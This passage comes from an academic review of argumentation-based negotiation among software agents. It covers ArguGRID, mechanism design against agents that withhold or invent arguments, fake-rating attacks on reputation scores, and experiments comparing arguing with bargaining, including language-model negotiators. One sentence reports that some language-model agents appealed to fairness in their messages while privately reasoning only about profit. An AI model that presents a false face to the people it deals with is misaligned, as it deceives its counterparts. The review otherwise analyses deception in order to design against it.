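| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly price | €10 | €40 | €10 |
| Support | 24 hours a day | 2 hours a day | 2 hours a day |

Al can tell Bob that a low price is what makes an offer attractive, so Bob knows to look for a cheaper service rather than one with better support. Each side gets one of its two wishes. Al could have shown its priorities with a counter-offer of €10 and two hours of support, so here the argument mainly saves Bob some guessing.

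### What the project built and tested

Toni, Grammatikou and colleagues (2008), in *The ArguGRID Platform*, describe how MARGO, GOLEM and the other components fit together. They were still testing the components and their integration at the time. The project had three business scenarios:

| Scenario | Task | What the researchers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E-procurement | Choose the parts of an electronic ordering system | Applied their decision method to an industrial purchasing problem |
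| Earth observation | Choose satellites to monitor a fire or an oil spill | Built demonstrators and tested the choice of satellites |
| Business migration | Find a site, a builder and suppliers for a factory abroad | Used it in worked examples |

Toni's later review reports validation only in the procurement and earth observation scenarios. Two industrial partners contributed their experience, the Greek firm cosmoONE to procurement and GMV to earth observation.

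The satellite test uses a method that Matt, Toni and Vaccari developed in *Dominant decisions by argumentation agents* for choices whose benefits are certain. A choice is dominant if it provides every benefit that any alternative provides. An objection to a choice is that an alternative achieves a goal that the choice may not, and the only possible answer is to prove that the choice achieves it too. The admissible choices, which can be defended against every objection, are therefore exactly the dominant ones.

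Often no choice is dominant, as when one supplier is cheap and the other punctual. Matt and colleagues then give each choice a score:

score = objections it can answer ÷ all objections to it

A choice with no objections against it scores 1. In the paper's example, a visitor to Imperial College wants a place to stay that is cheap, near and luxurious. A hotel with all three qualities scores 1. A student hall that is only cheap and near has answers to two of the three objections, so it scores 2/3. The Ritz scores 0, partly because the program has no information that it is luxurious. Another version of the method weights the goals. If low price has weight 2, nearness 3 and luxury 1, the formula gives the hotel 1 and the hall 5/6, though the paper prints these two results the wrong way round.

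A more serious flaw is that the scoring formula gives a supplier no credit for a benefit that no other supplier offers. Suppose Kappa offers only a low price and Delta only punctual delivery. Each faces one objection that it cannot answer, so both score 0. If Kappa lists the same product twice under different names, each listing's low price counters the objection that the other is cheap, so both listings score 1/2 while Delta still scores 0. Even if punctuality counts ten times as much as price, each Kappa listing scores 1/11 and Delta scores 0.

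The full oil-spill problem had five satellites, 57 rules and three goals, which concerned how detailed the images were, how often the satellite could take them, and how well they showed differences in intensity. Matt and colleagues solved it with CaSAPI and a separate web program that calculated the scores. For a simplified version with two satellites and one goal, they report scores of 1 for the first satellite and 0 for the second.

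The simplified version as printed does not produce this result. It contains no fact that would let either satellite achieve the goal, so there would be no objections and both would score 1. Adding the fact that the oil and water differ in temperature produces the reported scores, because only the first satellite has an infrared sensor.

The test shows that a program can apply an expert's rules to a realistic problem, but Matt and colleagues do not compare its choices with an expert's. They describe their early procurement experiments as encouraging and leave the method's performance on larger problems to later work.

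### Communities and ArguGRID compared

The two projects divide the work of arguing differently:

| | Communities of web services | ArguGRID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who argues | The lead service with newcomers and members, or members with each other | A buyer's or provider's agent, first internally and in some designs with the other side |
| Over what | Membership, its terms and who takes part in a composite service | Which services to combine, from whom and on what terms |
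| In which logic | Horn clauses from a consistent knowledge base | Rules and assumptions, which may conflict, with ranked goals |
| Is there a lead service? | Yes | No, the agents find each other and deal directly |

ArguGRID's agents deal with each other directly rather than through a lead service with interests of its own. But an agent buying a service has to find and compare providers itself, and find a replacement if its provider fails.

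Communities are better suited to long relationships because their contracts include guaranteed work and penalties. The contracts in Morge and colleagues' 2013 chapter are simple transactions that omit enforcement and penalties by design. If Delta missed the 1 June deadline, such a contract would not specify what Delta owed the buyer.

ArguGRID's agents are better at the initial choice of services because they can weigh conflicting reports about a provider, consider which goals matter most to the user, and combine services with different functions. The two approaches are compatible. A lead service could use the same reasoning to decide whether to give a member that was late another chance, and a buyer's agent could treat a whole community as one provider.

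According to *Argumentative agents for online deal-making* (2010), a news report published just after the ArguGRID project ended, several industrial partners intended to build parts of the system into their own products. Some academic partners had not ruled out founding a company to sell the results in the medium to long term. Researchers still work on the underlying logic, which was part of the 2025 solver competition.

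## Strategy, deception and reputation

A buyer's agent in ArguGRID can weigh a complaint about a supplier against the supplier's denial, but either could be a lie. Community protocols determine which messages an agent may send, but not whether a message is true or wise to send. Each agent decides for itself which true arguments to use or withhold, and whether to lie.

### Selecting, withholding and lying

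Suppose a flight service takes 12 seconds to confirm a booking and wants to join a community that requires confirmation within five. Suppose also that the lead service of another community wants to recruit a newcomer. Ten services joined that community last year. One got 100 jobs a month and the other nine got 10 each, so the average was 19.

| Choice | Flight service | Lead service |
| --- | --- | --- |
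| Select a true argument | "Our bookings rarely fail." | "We always pay our rewards on time." |
| Withhold a true argument | It does not mention the 12 seconds. | It quotes the average of 19 jobs and does not mention the favourite. |
| Make a false claim | "We confirm within five seconds." | "Every new member gets at least 19 jobs." |

Both protocols by Bentahar and colleagues let an agent choose which information to share and which to withhold. For example, if a newcomer challenges an average quoted by the lead service, the lead service can justify it with accurate totals. It need not mention that it favours one member, because a challenge only requires an agent to support what it has already said. False claims break the protocols' rules, but the other agent has no way to check them.

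The misleading average is as bad for the newcomer as the lie. In both cases it expects 19 jobs a month and will probably get 10, so at $5 per job it earns $45 a month less than it expected. Banning false statements would therefore not be enough to protect the newcomer.

### Choosing arguments for an uncertain listener

An honest agent also needs a strategy, because it has to guess which of its arguments will work. In *Arguing and negotiating using incomplete negotiators profiles*, Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis (2021) divide an agent's model of its opponent into three parts. The fixed part contains the arguments and attacks the agent is sure the opponent has. The uncertain part contains those the opponent may have, including conflicts where the agent does not know which argument attacks which. The control part contains the agent's own arguments, which it can add to the discussion if needed.

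Say the lead service wants the newcomer to accept the argument "Join, because members get plenty of work." It knows that the newcomer has a nearly full schedule, but not whether the newcomer counts this as a reason against joining. The newcomer may also have heard that the community favours certain members. The lead service has a reply to each objection: members may turn down jobs when they are busy, and a new rota now shares out the work. The two unknowns give four possible profiles of the newcomer:

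| Objects to the workload? | Has heard about favourites? | No reply | Busy members may refuse | New rota | Both replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Joins | Joins | Joins | Joins |
| Yes | No | Refuses | Joins | Refuses | Joins |
| No | Yes | Refuses | Refuses | Joins | Joins |
| Yes | Yes | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Joins |

Only the two replies together work for every profile, so the lead service sends both with its offer. In general, the agent has to answer a question with three layers:

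Is there a set of control arguments such that, for every profile, some extension contains the argument for the offer?

Ten yes-or-no unknowns give 1,024 profiles, so the agent passes the question to a specialised solver. If no set works for all the profiles, the solver can look for one that works for as many as possible. But the method doesn't use probabilities, so a very unlikely profile counts as much as a common one.

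Dimopoulos and colleagues tested the method on pairs of randomly generated agents with 40 arguments each. In one set of tests, the agents agreed in 23% of negotiations when they had no control arguments. The rate rose to 49% with three control arguments that attacked few others, and to 78% with the largest number of control arguments and attacks. In another set, the rate fell from 88% when agents knew their opponents completely to 29% when they were most uncertain about them.

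The researchers assume that an agent's model of its opponent may be incomplete but contains no mistakes. They also tested even less complete models by giving opponents extra arguments that the model omitted entirely. Even when there were half as many extra arguments as arguments in the model, the agents agreed in 42% to 78% of negotiations, depending on their control arguments. They did not test models that include arguments the opponent does not have.

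The listeners in these tests are also very easy to persuade. A listener adds the control arguments it receives to its own knowledge, along with the attacks the sender says they make, and none of its existing arguments can attack them. If the lead service had invented the new rota, the newcomer would still believe in it. The rise in agreement therefore shows the value of arguments that the listener cannot rebut, but real opponents will often have a rebuttal.

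### Persuading people

People do not add every argument they hear to their beliefs. In *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) built a chatbot that chooses arguments by estimating what a person believes and what the person cares about, which they call concerns. They illustrate differences in belief with a student who will not join a programme to stop smoking. The student may fear losing weight from anxiety or gaining weight from snacking, and each fear needs a different answer. They illustrate differences in concerns with a hospital fundraiser who stops a professor. The professor may believe both that the hospital funds cancer research and that it buys hearing equipment, but probably cares more about the research.

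The chatbot argued with each user about whether British universities should keep charging tuition fees of £9,000 a year, always taking the side the user opposed. The researchers wrote 146 arguments and asked groups of 80 people how much they agreed with each. They stored the answers as probability distributions because an average can hide a split between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Other volunteers labelled the arguments with concerns such as fairness or student finances, and 110 people ranked the concerns. The researchers used these rankings to train a program to predict a new person's priorities from age, personality and similar information.

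The chatbot scores a move on concerns by

1 − average share of people who prefer a concern it passed over to one it addressed.

If 80% of people care more about student finances than about how universities are run, an argument about finances scores 0.8 and one about management scores 0.2. The chatbot combines this score with its prediction of the person's belief at the end of the dialogue, and simulates 1,000 possible continuations before each move. The person replies by picking counterarguments from a menu.

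The researchers compared this chatbot with one that picked its counterarguments at random. People rated their opinion before and after on a scale from −3 to 3.

| | Tailored arguments | Random arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 126 | 119 |
| Average change in opinion | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved towards the chatbot's position | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |

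The change was statistically significant only for the tailored chatbot, and Hadoux and colleagues conclude that tailoring helps, though they call the gains modest. Even that conclusion overstates the evidence, because a significant change in one group but not the other does not establish a difference between the groups, and the averages differ by only 0.023 on a six-point range. The tailored chatbot moved more people in both directions. When the chatbot answered every objection, the random version had the larger average change, 0.203 against 0.165.

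Those conversations also test whether Dung's semantics predicts what people will believe. The chatbot's position belonged to the grounded extension in every conversation, yet most people hardly changed their minds. An agent that negotiates with a person cannot assume that a defended argument will persuade them.

### When honesty pays

A lead service could avoid having to guess what applicants are hiding by finding rules under which they gain nothing by hiding it. Designing rules so that self-interested agents behave well is called mechanism design, and Rahwan and Larson (2008) were the first to apply it to Dung's frameworks, in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*. In their mechanism, all agents submit their arguments at the same time and a judge accepts the grounded extension. The mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent can do better by submitting only some of its arguments, whatever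 the others submit.

It is not strategy-proof in general. Take the earlier dispute over the flight service's speed, with each argument now in the hands of a particular agent:

| Argument | Held by | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: Admit this service, because it is fast. | The applicant | |
| B: It does not deliver the speed it advertises. | A client | A |
| C: The delays were a network fault. | Another member | B |
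| D: The network ran normally that week. | The applicant | C |

D rests on a measured log, so C does not attack it back. If the applicant submits both A and D, the judge accepts D and rejects C. The judge then accepts B, which defeats A. If the applicant withholds D, the judge accepts C, rejects B and admits the service. The applicant has said nothing false, but it gets in by leaving another member's mistake uncorrected.

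If D attacks C, C attacks B and B attacks A, then D is an indirect attacker of A because the chain has an odd number of attacks. An even number would make the first argument an indirect defender of the last. Adding an argument can cause an accepted one to lose its acceptance only if the new argument attacks it directly or indirectly. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé use this in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* to prove that, when each agent wants one particular argument accepted, an agent can safely submit all its arguments if none of them directly or indirectly attacks the one it wants accepted.

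The 2008 paper assumes instead that agents want as many of their arguments accepted as possible. The applicant then gains nothing by hiding D, because doing so only swaps one accepted argument for another. Hiding D helps once the applicant has two arguments that depend on its speed. The condition is therefore stricter, and an agent's arguments may not attack one another, directly or indirectly.

Rahwan and Larson present their condition as both necessary and sufficient, but their proof of necessity uses a single graph. A variation on the example shows that the condition is not necessary. Suppose the applicant can also prove that the client's complaint was about a different airline. This defeats B whatever happens to C and D, so the judge accepts all three of the applicant's arguments. The applicant therefore has no reason to hide D, even though D still attacks A indirectly.

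All this concerns agents that hide arguments, but agents can also lie by making arguments up. Rahwan and Larson assume that an outside verifier can tell whether an agent really has an argument and expels any agent that invents one. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé drop the verifier and need a further condition, which is that no argument outside the agent's own set could defend the one it wants accepted. The flight example also fails this condition, because an applicant that knew nothing about the network could invent C.

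Few real disputes will meet that condition, since it excludes every case in which a lie would help. The condition on hiding is more useful, because it shows that the lead service should look for facts that count against the applicant and that only the applicant holds. If the network operator also submits D, the applicant gains nothing by hiding it. Pan, Larson and Rahwan study the same question for preferred extensions in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*.

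### Records and penalties

The lead service can also wait and measure how another service performs. Bonatti, Oliveira and colleagues, in *On the integration of trust with negotiation, argumentation and semantics*, define trust as an expectation about what an agent will do after it has made a commitment. They give the example of a service that promises to invert an n × n matrix in n² × 200 milliseconds, which is 20 seconds when n is 10. A client can time the work and use the result next time to decide what to believe and what to put in the contract.

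The lead service can detect a large exaggeration quickly. The flight service that needs 12 seconds will miss a five-second limit on its first booking. Small exaggerations take longer to detect. Suppose the contract requires a service to confirm 95% of bookings on time, and the lead service penalises any member with three or more late bookings out of 20. A service whose true rate is only 85% has about a 60% chance of being penalised, while one whose true rate is 95% still has about an 8% chance. At ten bookings a month, the lead service needs two months to collect even this much evidence.

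An agent that cares only about money will lie if

gain from the lie > chance of detection × penalty.

If false admission is worth $300 to the slower service, the penalty has to exceed $300 ÷ 0.6 = $500 to deter it. An honest service then faces an expected cost of about $38 despite doing nothing wrong, so some may stay away. Bonatti and colleagues suggest stricter contracts and heavier sanctions for partners with less credibility. This would spare members with a good record but fall hardest on newcomers.

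Penalties can also be applied to the lead service if its claim is in the contract. Suppose it promises a newcomer 19 jobs and agrees to pay $5 for each one it fails to deliver. A newcomer that gets only 10 then loses nothing by having believed the claim. But the lead service owes nothing if it mentioned the 19 jobs only as an argument for joining.

### Reputation

An agent that has never dealt with another has no records of past contracts to judge it by, but it can use reputation, which pools the experience of many agents. In *Game theory based web services collaborative mechanism* (Clacens and Goffart, 2011), a lead service cannot rely on an applicant's account of its own quality, so it pays an outside information service for a report. A poor applicant can bribe the information service to lie, and the information service must then weigh the bribe against the loss of the community's trust.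 If it earns $10 per report, expects 20 more orders from the community and has a 50% chance of being found out, lying costs it $100 on average, so it gains by accepting any larger bribe.

Communities have reputations as well. Yahyaoui, Maamar and colleagues (2008), in *On the reputation of communities of Web services*, propose measures for both users and providers that have to choose between communities. In *Analyzing communities of web services using incentives*, users rate the quality they received and how responsive the community was. A simple score built from these two ratings is

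R = w × S + (1 − w) × T,

where S is the average rating for quality, T is the average rating for responsiveness, both run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight given to quality. With S = 0.6, T = 0.9 and w = 0.7, the community scores 0.69.

A community can raise S by submitting false ratings. If it has 100 honest ratings and adds 25 perfect ones, S rises to 85/125 = 0.68 and R to about 0.75. A rival that adds 25 ratings of zero instead brings S down to 0.48 and R to about 0.61. To lift an average of s to a target t, a community with n honest ratings needs

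k = n × (t − s) ÷ (1 − t)

perfect ones. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 takes 100 false ratings if there are 100 honest ones, and 10,000 if there are 10,000. New communities, about which users know least, are the easiest to misrepresent.

A lead service could improve T without inventing anything. If users judge responsiveness by how quickly the lead service assigns their requests, it can immediately assign each one to a busy member, and users wait just as long as before.

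*On the Reputation of Agent-Based Web Services* (Khosravifar, Bentahar and colleagues, 2010) uses game theory to study what discourages services from obtaining fake feedback. For communities, the incentives paper assigns a controller agent to examine the log of users' ratings. This helps only if the controller can tell false ratings from true ones and has no stake in the result. Wang (2010) points out that the people or programs that run a reputation system may themselves want to promote one service and discredit another. Wang proposes rewarding honest agents with more consumers, who join their communities and follow their advice.

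### Why trust and argumentation need each other

An agent that cannot check a justification has to rely on its trust in the source. The newcomer needed such trust because it could not verify the lead service's records, although they were accurate. Trust also depends on arguments, because a record of late bookings does not show why they were late. In an example from Bonatti and colleagues, a courier missed a delivery because the driver had flu. A customer who believes this explanation may trust the courier as much as before.

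Excuses can determine whether a service has kept its contract. Suppose a flight service confirmed 80 of 100 bookings on time and attributes 16 of the 20 late ones to the network. If the lead service accepts the excuse and excludes those 16, the flight service was on time for 80 of 84 bookings, or 95.2%, which meets a 95% requirement. Otherwise its rate is 80% and it owes a penalty. By the same logic, the lead service should give no credit for bookings that were on time only through luck, but no service has a reason to report those.

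Arguments can also make a reputation score more informative. A listener can't examine a bare "0.6", but if the agent reporting it adds that most of the complaints date from one week in March, the listener can check that week or decide that it no longer matters. The listener may also have different priorities from the agent, and a single score doesn't show, for example, that a generally reliable service fails whenever the deadline is short.

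Matt and colleagues' 2010 method estimates how far to trust an agent by combining statistics about its past behaviour with arguments based on its current and past contracts. According to Bonatti and colleagues, it predicted behaviour significantly better than statistics alone, except when the agent making the judgement was very cautious, when the two did equally well. It also gave the agents being assessed more reason to honour their contracts.

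The hardest problem in combining trust and argumentation is that each can depend on the other. The lead service will accept the excuse about the network if it trusts the flight service, and it will trust the flight service if it accepts the excuse. A service with a good reputation could then keep it by excusing every failure, while one with a bad reputation could not recover even if its excuses were true. Evidence from a third party, such as the network operator's log, removes this circularity only if the third party is honest.

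Bonatti and colleagues list further open questions. They call for definitions of acceptance that account for the reliability of the source as well as the attacks. They want agents to measure ignorance separately from distrust, so that agents can tell a newcomer with no record from a service with a bad one. Composite services add another difficulty, because trust in a group is not the sum of trust in its members. A flight service and a hotel service may each work as promised and still fail in combination, for instance if one confirms too late for the other.

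## Whether arguing produces better agreements than bargaining

Exchanging reasons is worth the effort only if it leads to better agreements than trading offers. The community prototypes cannot show whether it does, because Bentahar and colleagues never ran the same services without letting them exchange reasons. Other researchers have compared negotiation with and without reasons, using simulated agents, people and language models.

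### What counts as better

One way of negotiating can be better than another because it produces more agreements, because the agreements are worth more to both sides together, because they are worth more to one side, or because it takes fewer messages. These measures can conflict. Suppose a lead service negotiates with 100 newcomers by each method, with these invented results:

| | Offers only | Offers and reasons |
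| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreements | 60 | 80 |
| Average joint gain per agreement | $100 | $90 |
| Newcomer's part of that gain | $50 | $30 |
| Messages per negotiation | 6 | 15 |

Arguing raises the total gain from $6,000 (60 agreements averaging $100) to $7,200 (80 agreements averaging $90). But the newcomers' total falls from $3,000 to $2,400, and the lead service takes all the improvement. The lower average doesn't by itself show that anyone lost, since it could fall just because the extra agreements were difficult ones with little to gain. Arguing also takes 900 more messages, so it pays overall only if a message costs less than $1,200 ÷ 900, or about $1.33.

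A fair test also has to separate the effect of exchanging reasons from the effects of what usually comes with it. A seller that asks a customer why she wants a car learns her goal, can suggest a flight instead, and gets another round of bargaining. If they then reach a deal, the cause could be the extra information, the extra option or the extra round, and there may be a simpler way to provide it.

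### Correcting mistaken prices and obligations

Pasquier and colleagues, who devised the car-hire example, tested the idea behind it in a simulation. Each agent has four plans for reaching its goal, and each plan needs certain resources, some of which the other agent may own. The agents know every plan, but they misjudge the value of each other's resources by up to 70% in either direction. No agent will pay more for a resource than it estimates the resource is worth.

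In one condition the agents only bargain. They start with their cheapest plans, make gradual concessions, and move on to the next plan if the talks fail. In the other, they ask about each other's goals after a failure. If one agent knows a plan that it thinks would be cheaper for the other, it says so, and the listener adjusts its estimates to match. They then bargain again.

The researchers ran both conditions on 84,100 randomly generated cases for each of three kinds of encounter. The table shows how many more goals the agents reached with questions:

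| Encounter | Agent | Extra goals per 100 negotiations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One buys, the other sells | Buyer | 2.2 |
| Both need resources, only one may ask and advise | Agent that receives the advice | 4.2 |
| Both need resources, only one may ask and advise | Agent that gives the advice | 0.2 |
| Both need resources, both may ask and advise | Both agents together | 8.1 |

These averages include many cases in which questions could make no difference, because a buyer that overestimated the seller's prices always got a deal by bargaining alone. Only buyers that underestimated the prices could benefit from questions, since they never got a deal by bargaining alone. When buyer and seller both underestimated, the buyer reached 13.4 more goals per 100 negotiations with questions than without them.

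That last figure conflicts with another in the same table. Across all the seller's errors, a buyer that underestimated gained only 4.3 goals per 100. Pasquier and colleagues also report that asking questions never made the buyer lose a goal. If so, the average would have to be at least about half of 13.4. The effect's direction is clear, but its size for buyers remains uncertain.

Questions also made agreements cheaper. In cases where both agents reached their goals with or without questions, letting both ask lowered the total cost of their plans by 67.6. A plan needs about four resources with an average value of 275, so the saving is roughly 3% of the two plans' combined cost. However, the simulation measures costs by the agents' own estimates, which the advice changes. In the paper's worked example, an agent's cost falls from 1,200 to 1,191, but 1,191 is its revised estimate, not what it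 paid.

Advice could also hurt the agent that gave it. When only one agent could advise, and it overestimated the other's resources while the other underestimated its own, the adviser reached 1.8 fewer goals per 100. An agent that receives advice reconsiders all its plans, including those it had dropped, while the adviser keeps dropping plans after each failure and may run out. Questions also increased the number of messages.

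Pasquier and colleagues argue that no bargaining method could have reached the missing deals, since the two sides' acceptable prices did not overlap. This is true only if the agents' estimates stay fixed. A buyer whose offer of $200 fails can infer that cars cost more than she thought and raise her limit without hearing a reason. The bargaining-only agents never learn from a refusal, so the comparison partly measures the effect of being able to learn about prices. Because all the agents know every plan from the start, the simulation also does not test the discovery in the picture and mirror example, where one agent told the other about a method it did not know.

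Agents can also be mistaken about what they owe each other. In a community, one flight service might ask another to take over a booking in return for an earlier favour that the other has no record of. Karunatillake and colleagues simulated agents whose roles and relationships create such obligations, and let them argue about which obligations exist. In their 2009 experiments, arguing helped agents with imperfect knowledge, but its benefits were smaller when resources were plentiful.

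*Managing Social Influences through Argumentation-Based Negotiation* (2006), an earlier study by the same group, tested agents that had to allocate work. Arguing helped them even when they knew very little about their obligations, and it was more efficient early in an encounter than late. Pasquier and colleagues instead designed their agents to argue only after bargaining has failed. They feared that a seller that learned a buyer's goal too soon might hide its cheap cars to sell a more profitable plane ticket. Arguing early saves time if both sides benefit from correcting a mistake, but it is risky if one side can exploit what it learns.

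### Defending a rejected proposal

Kok, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the Benfits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*, studied agents that have to choose a joint course of action. The agents share one goal but also have their own. In the arguing condition, agents can ask why another agent made a proposal, and can attack and defend the reasons. In the comparison condition, they can only propose and reject options. Agents using a third strategy, the baseline, propose every option they know and never reject any.

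| Average over 1,000 scenarios | Propose and reject | Argue | Propose everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves | About 14 | About 26 | Not reported |
| Total value of the outcome to the agents | About 5 | About 10 | Similar to arguing |

Arguing doubled the average value of a dialogue and nearly doubled the number of moves, so the value per move hardly changed. Much of the difference in value arose because agents that could not argue often rejected every proposal, and a dialogue without an outcome counts as zero. For example, if these agents had reached an outcome worth 10 in half their dialogues and none in the rest, their average would have been 5, even if the outcomes they did reach were as good as those of the arguing agents.

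The third strategy seriously weakens the claim that reasons lead to better decisions, because it recovered about as much value as arguing did without involving any reasons. The agents needed a way to avoid losing useful proposals to rejection. Arguing lets an agent defend a rejected proposal and bring it back, but a rule against rejecting anything also prevents the loss. A researcher who had tested only the first two strategies would have credited the whole improvement to argumentation.

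Kok and colleagues defend arguing on the grounds that it lets agents be rational and self-interested and leaves a record of which proposals were poor and why. Their defence is stronger for negotiation than for the shared decisions they tested. An airline that could never reject an offer would have to sell its seats at any price. The nearest practical equivalent would be for both sides to list every contract they could accept and look for a match. This would find a deal whenever one existed, but it would also reveal each side's limits. The experiment is therefore not evidence for or against the usefulness of giving reasons in negotiation.

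### Revealing goals to a person

Gal, D'souza and colleagues (2009), in *The Effects of Goal Revelation on Computer-Mediated Negotiation*, tested questions about goals on 22 people, who played a board game in pairs on a grid of coloured squares. To move onto a square, a player has to hand in a chip of the same colour. Reaching the goal square earns 100 points, and every unused chip earns 10. The players can see the board and each other's chips, but each knows only their own goal. For up to four minutes, they take turns offering to exchange chips.

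Ten of the people could only make, accept and reject offers. The other twelve could also respond to an offer by asking what the other player's goal was. That player could then reveal it or make a new offer. Both groups played the same 65 games. The gains below are the points a player earned beyond what they would have had without a deal.

| | Offers only | Questions allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games that ended in agreement | 38 | 47 |
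| Joint gain, all games | 61 | 72 |
| Where someone revealed a goal: gain of the player who revealed it | 23 | 41 |
| Where someone revealed a goal: gain of the player who asked | 9 | 8 |

In the last two rows, the offers-only figures belong to players in the same positions in the same games.

People who revealed their goals gained, and those who asked them to do so neither gained nor lost. This contradicts the usual fear that disclosure weakens a negotiator. Most of those who revealed a goal needed the other player's chips to reach it, whereas most of those who asked could reach theirs alone. Once the people asking knew the other player's goal, they could offer the chips that player needed and keep the ones they needed themselves.

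But the result depended partly on players' generosity. In games where someone revealed a goal, the players who could manage alone scored an average of 9 points less than they would have without a deal. The corresponding players in the offers-only group scored 15 less. A software agent that only maximises its own score would have refused such exchanges. The game also gave players no way to lie about their goals.

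The evidence that questions led to more agreements is weaker than Gal and colleagues suggest. Sixteen games succeeded only with questions and seven only without them. If questions made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. The researchers report a significant chi-squared value of 3.92, but that value tests whether the games that succeeded in one group also tended to succeed in the other. With so few people in each group, one or two unusually generous players could also have shifted the results.

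### Language models with and without words

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is the closest recent test of offers alone. A seller and a buyer have ten rounds to agree on how many units the buyer will take and what it will pay in total. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make, and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40).

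Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played this game against copies of themselves. In one version they could add messages in ordinary language to their offers, and in the other they could only send numbers and accept or reject offers. Each version had 2,160 negotiations.

| | With messages | Numbers only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreements | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |
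| Joint value, as share of the maximum | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| The same, for each provider's strongest model | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| The same, for each provider's weakest model | 91.0% | 87.7% |

Messages helped slightly on every measure, mostly for the weaker models. They seem to have helped agents reach a deal more than improve it. Failed negotiations count as zero in the joint value, so dividing it by the share of agreements gives the average value of a completed deal, which is 96.5% with messages and 96.3% without.

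For some models, messages affected how the gain was divided more than they affected its total. Removing messages raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% when GPT-5-mini played both sides, but it helped the seller with two of Google's models. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change. A firm that lets its agent send messages may therefore get a larger or smaller share, even if the total hardly changes.

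The experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons, because agents could write anything in their messages. Some agents appealed to fairness in public while reasoning privately about their own profit. The messages may have produced the extra agreements by conveying facts, applying pressure, or making the offers easier to understand. Albayaydh and Zhao also compared free conversation with stricter rules, but they varied the format of the negotiation, not whether agents could justify their offers.

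People may not need to give reasons to agree on a simple price. In an experiment in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), any price from $225,000 to $235,000 suited both sides. People who could exchange only numbers still settled at around $230,000, the midpoint. Four small OpenAI models did worse under the same restriction. As buyers, they all opened at $225,000 and stuck rigidly to it, and two revealed their limits early.

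### Information without an argument

Agents ask about each other's goals and priorities mainly to learn them. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a language model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, delivery time and warranty. In some conditions, the prompt told an agent directly which terms mattered most to the other side. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each completed deal from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, the agent's ideal.

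| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Joint score | Failed negotiations | Joint score with failures as zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.95 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.97 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.99 |

Among completed deals, the joint score was about 5% higher when both sides knew each other's priorities. But when the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the seller did worse and the buyer did better. If failed negotiations are counted as zero, which the paper does not do, the condition in which only the seller was informed is the worst of the four.

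Halfway through the negotiation, informed buyers' stated beliefs about the seller's priorities were more than 70% accurate, but the agents failed to use this knowledge to make exchanges. A seller that gave up the car model it preferred got almost no extra money in return, as the price differed by less than $1,000. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

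Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents plan each offer by naming something to concede and something to demand in return. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no closer to the best available. Nothing suggests that planning helped, but the rise in failures may be due to chance, since negotiations between uninformed agents without a plan failed 13% of the time in one experiment and 5% in the other.

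Even honest answers to questions about priorities would probably not have helped the agent that asked, given the models used. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B and were replicated on DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025. Newer models might do better, and *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, 13 models each played 1,800 price negotiations against a program whose limit, urgency and attitude were hidden.

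The number of agreements is a poor measure of performance when nearly every negotiation succeeds. Twelve of the 13 models reached agreement more than 93% of the time when a deal was possible, but they captured between 52% and 69% of the available gain. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached the most agreements and captured the lowest share of the twelve. A fixed rule that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer agreed 99.9% of the time but captured only 39%.

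The program adds a message to each offer, and in some versions the wording gives honest hints about the program's attitude. Every model captured less of the gain when it received these hints, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. The models did worse because they reacted to the tone of the messages. The researchers found that warm messages led them to concede too much, and that messages applying pressure made their play brittle.

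Zhang and colleagues also gave some models the exact probabilities of the program's possible limits and attitudes, worked out from the negotiation so far. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and a near-optimal strategy, and 18% of the gap for Grok 4.20. When told the program's actual limit, urgency and attitude, both models closed the whole gap. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini hardly improved in either case. Capable models can therefore use exact facts about the other side, but asking about goals will not reliably reveal a negotiator's limit.

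### Separating reasons from what comes with them

The comparisons differ in what they gave one group of agents or people and withheld from the other:

| Comparison | Extra information | Extra options | Extra turns | Reasons that the other side can dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pasquier and colleagues | Yes | Yes, dropped plans return | Yes | No, the listener believes all advice |
| Kok and colleagues | Yes | Yes, rejected proposals return | Yes | Yes |
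| Gal and colleagues | Yes | No | No, same time limit | No |
| Liang and Xu | Possibly | No | No, same limit on rounds | Possibly, within free text |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |

Argumentation differs from disclosure in that agents can attack and defend reasons, and only Kok and colleagues clearly tested this. However, they changed everything else at the same time, and their simplest baseline achieved the same result. Gal and colleagues planned the most useful missing control, a game in which players can see each other's goals without asking.

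The newcomer that expects ten jobs a month, when the community's records show 19 or 20, could serve as a test with four versions:

1. The agents exchange offers only.
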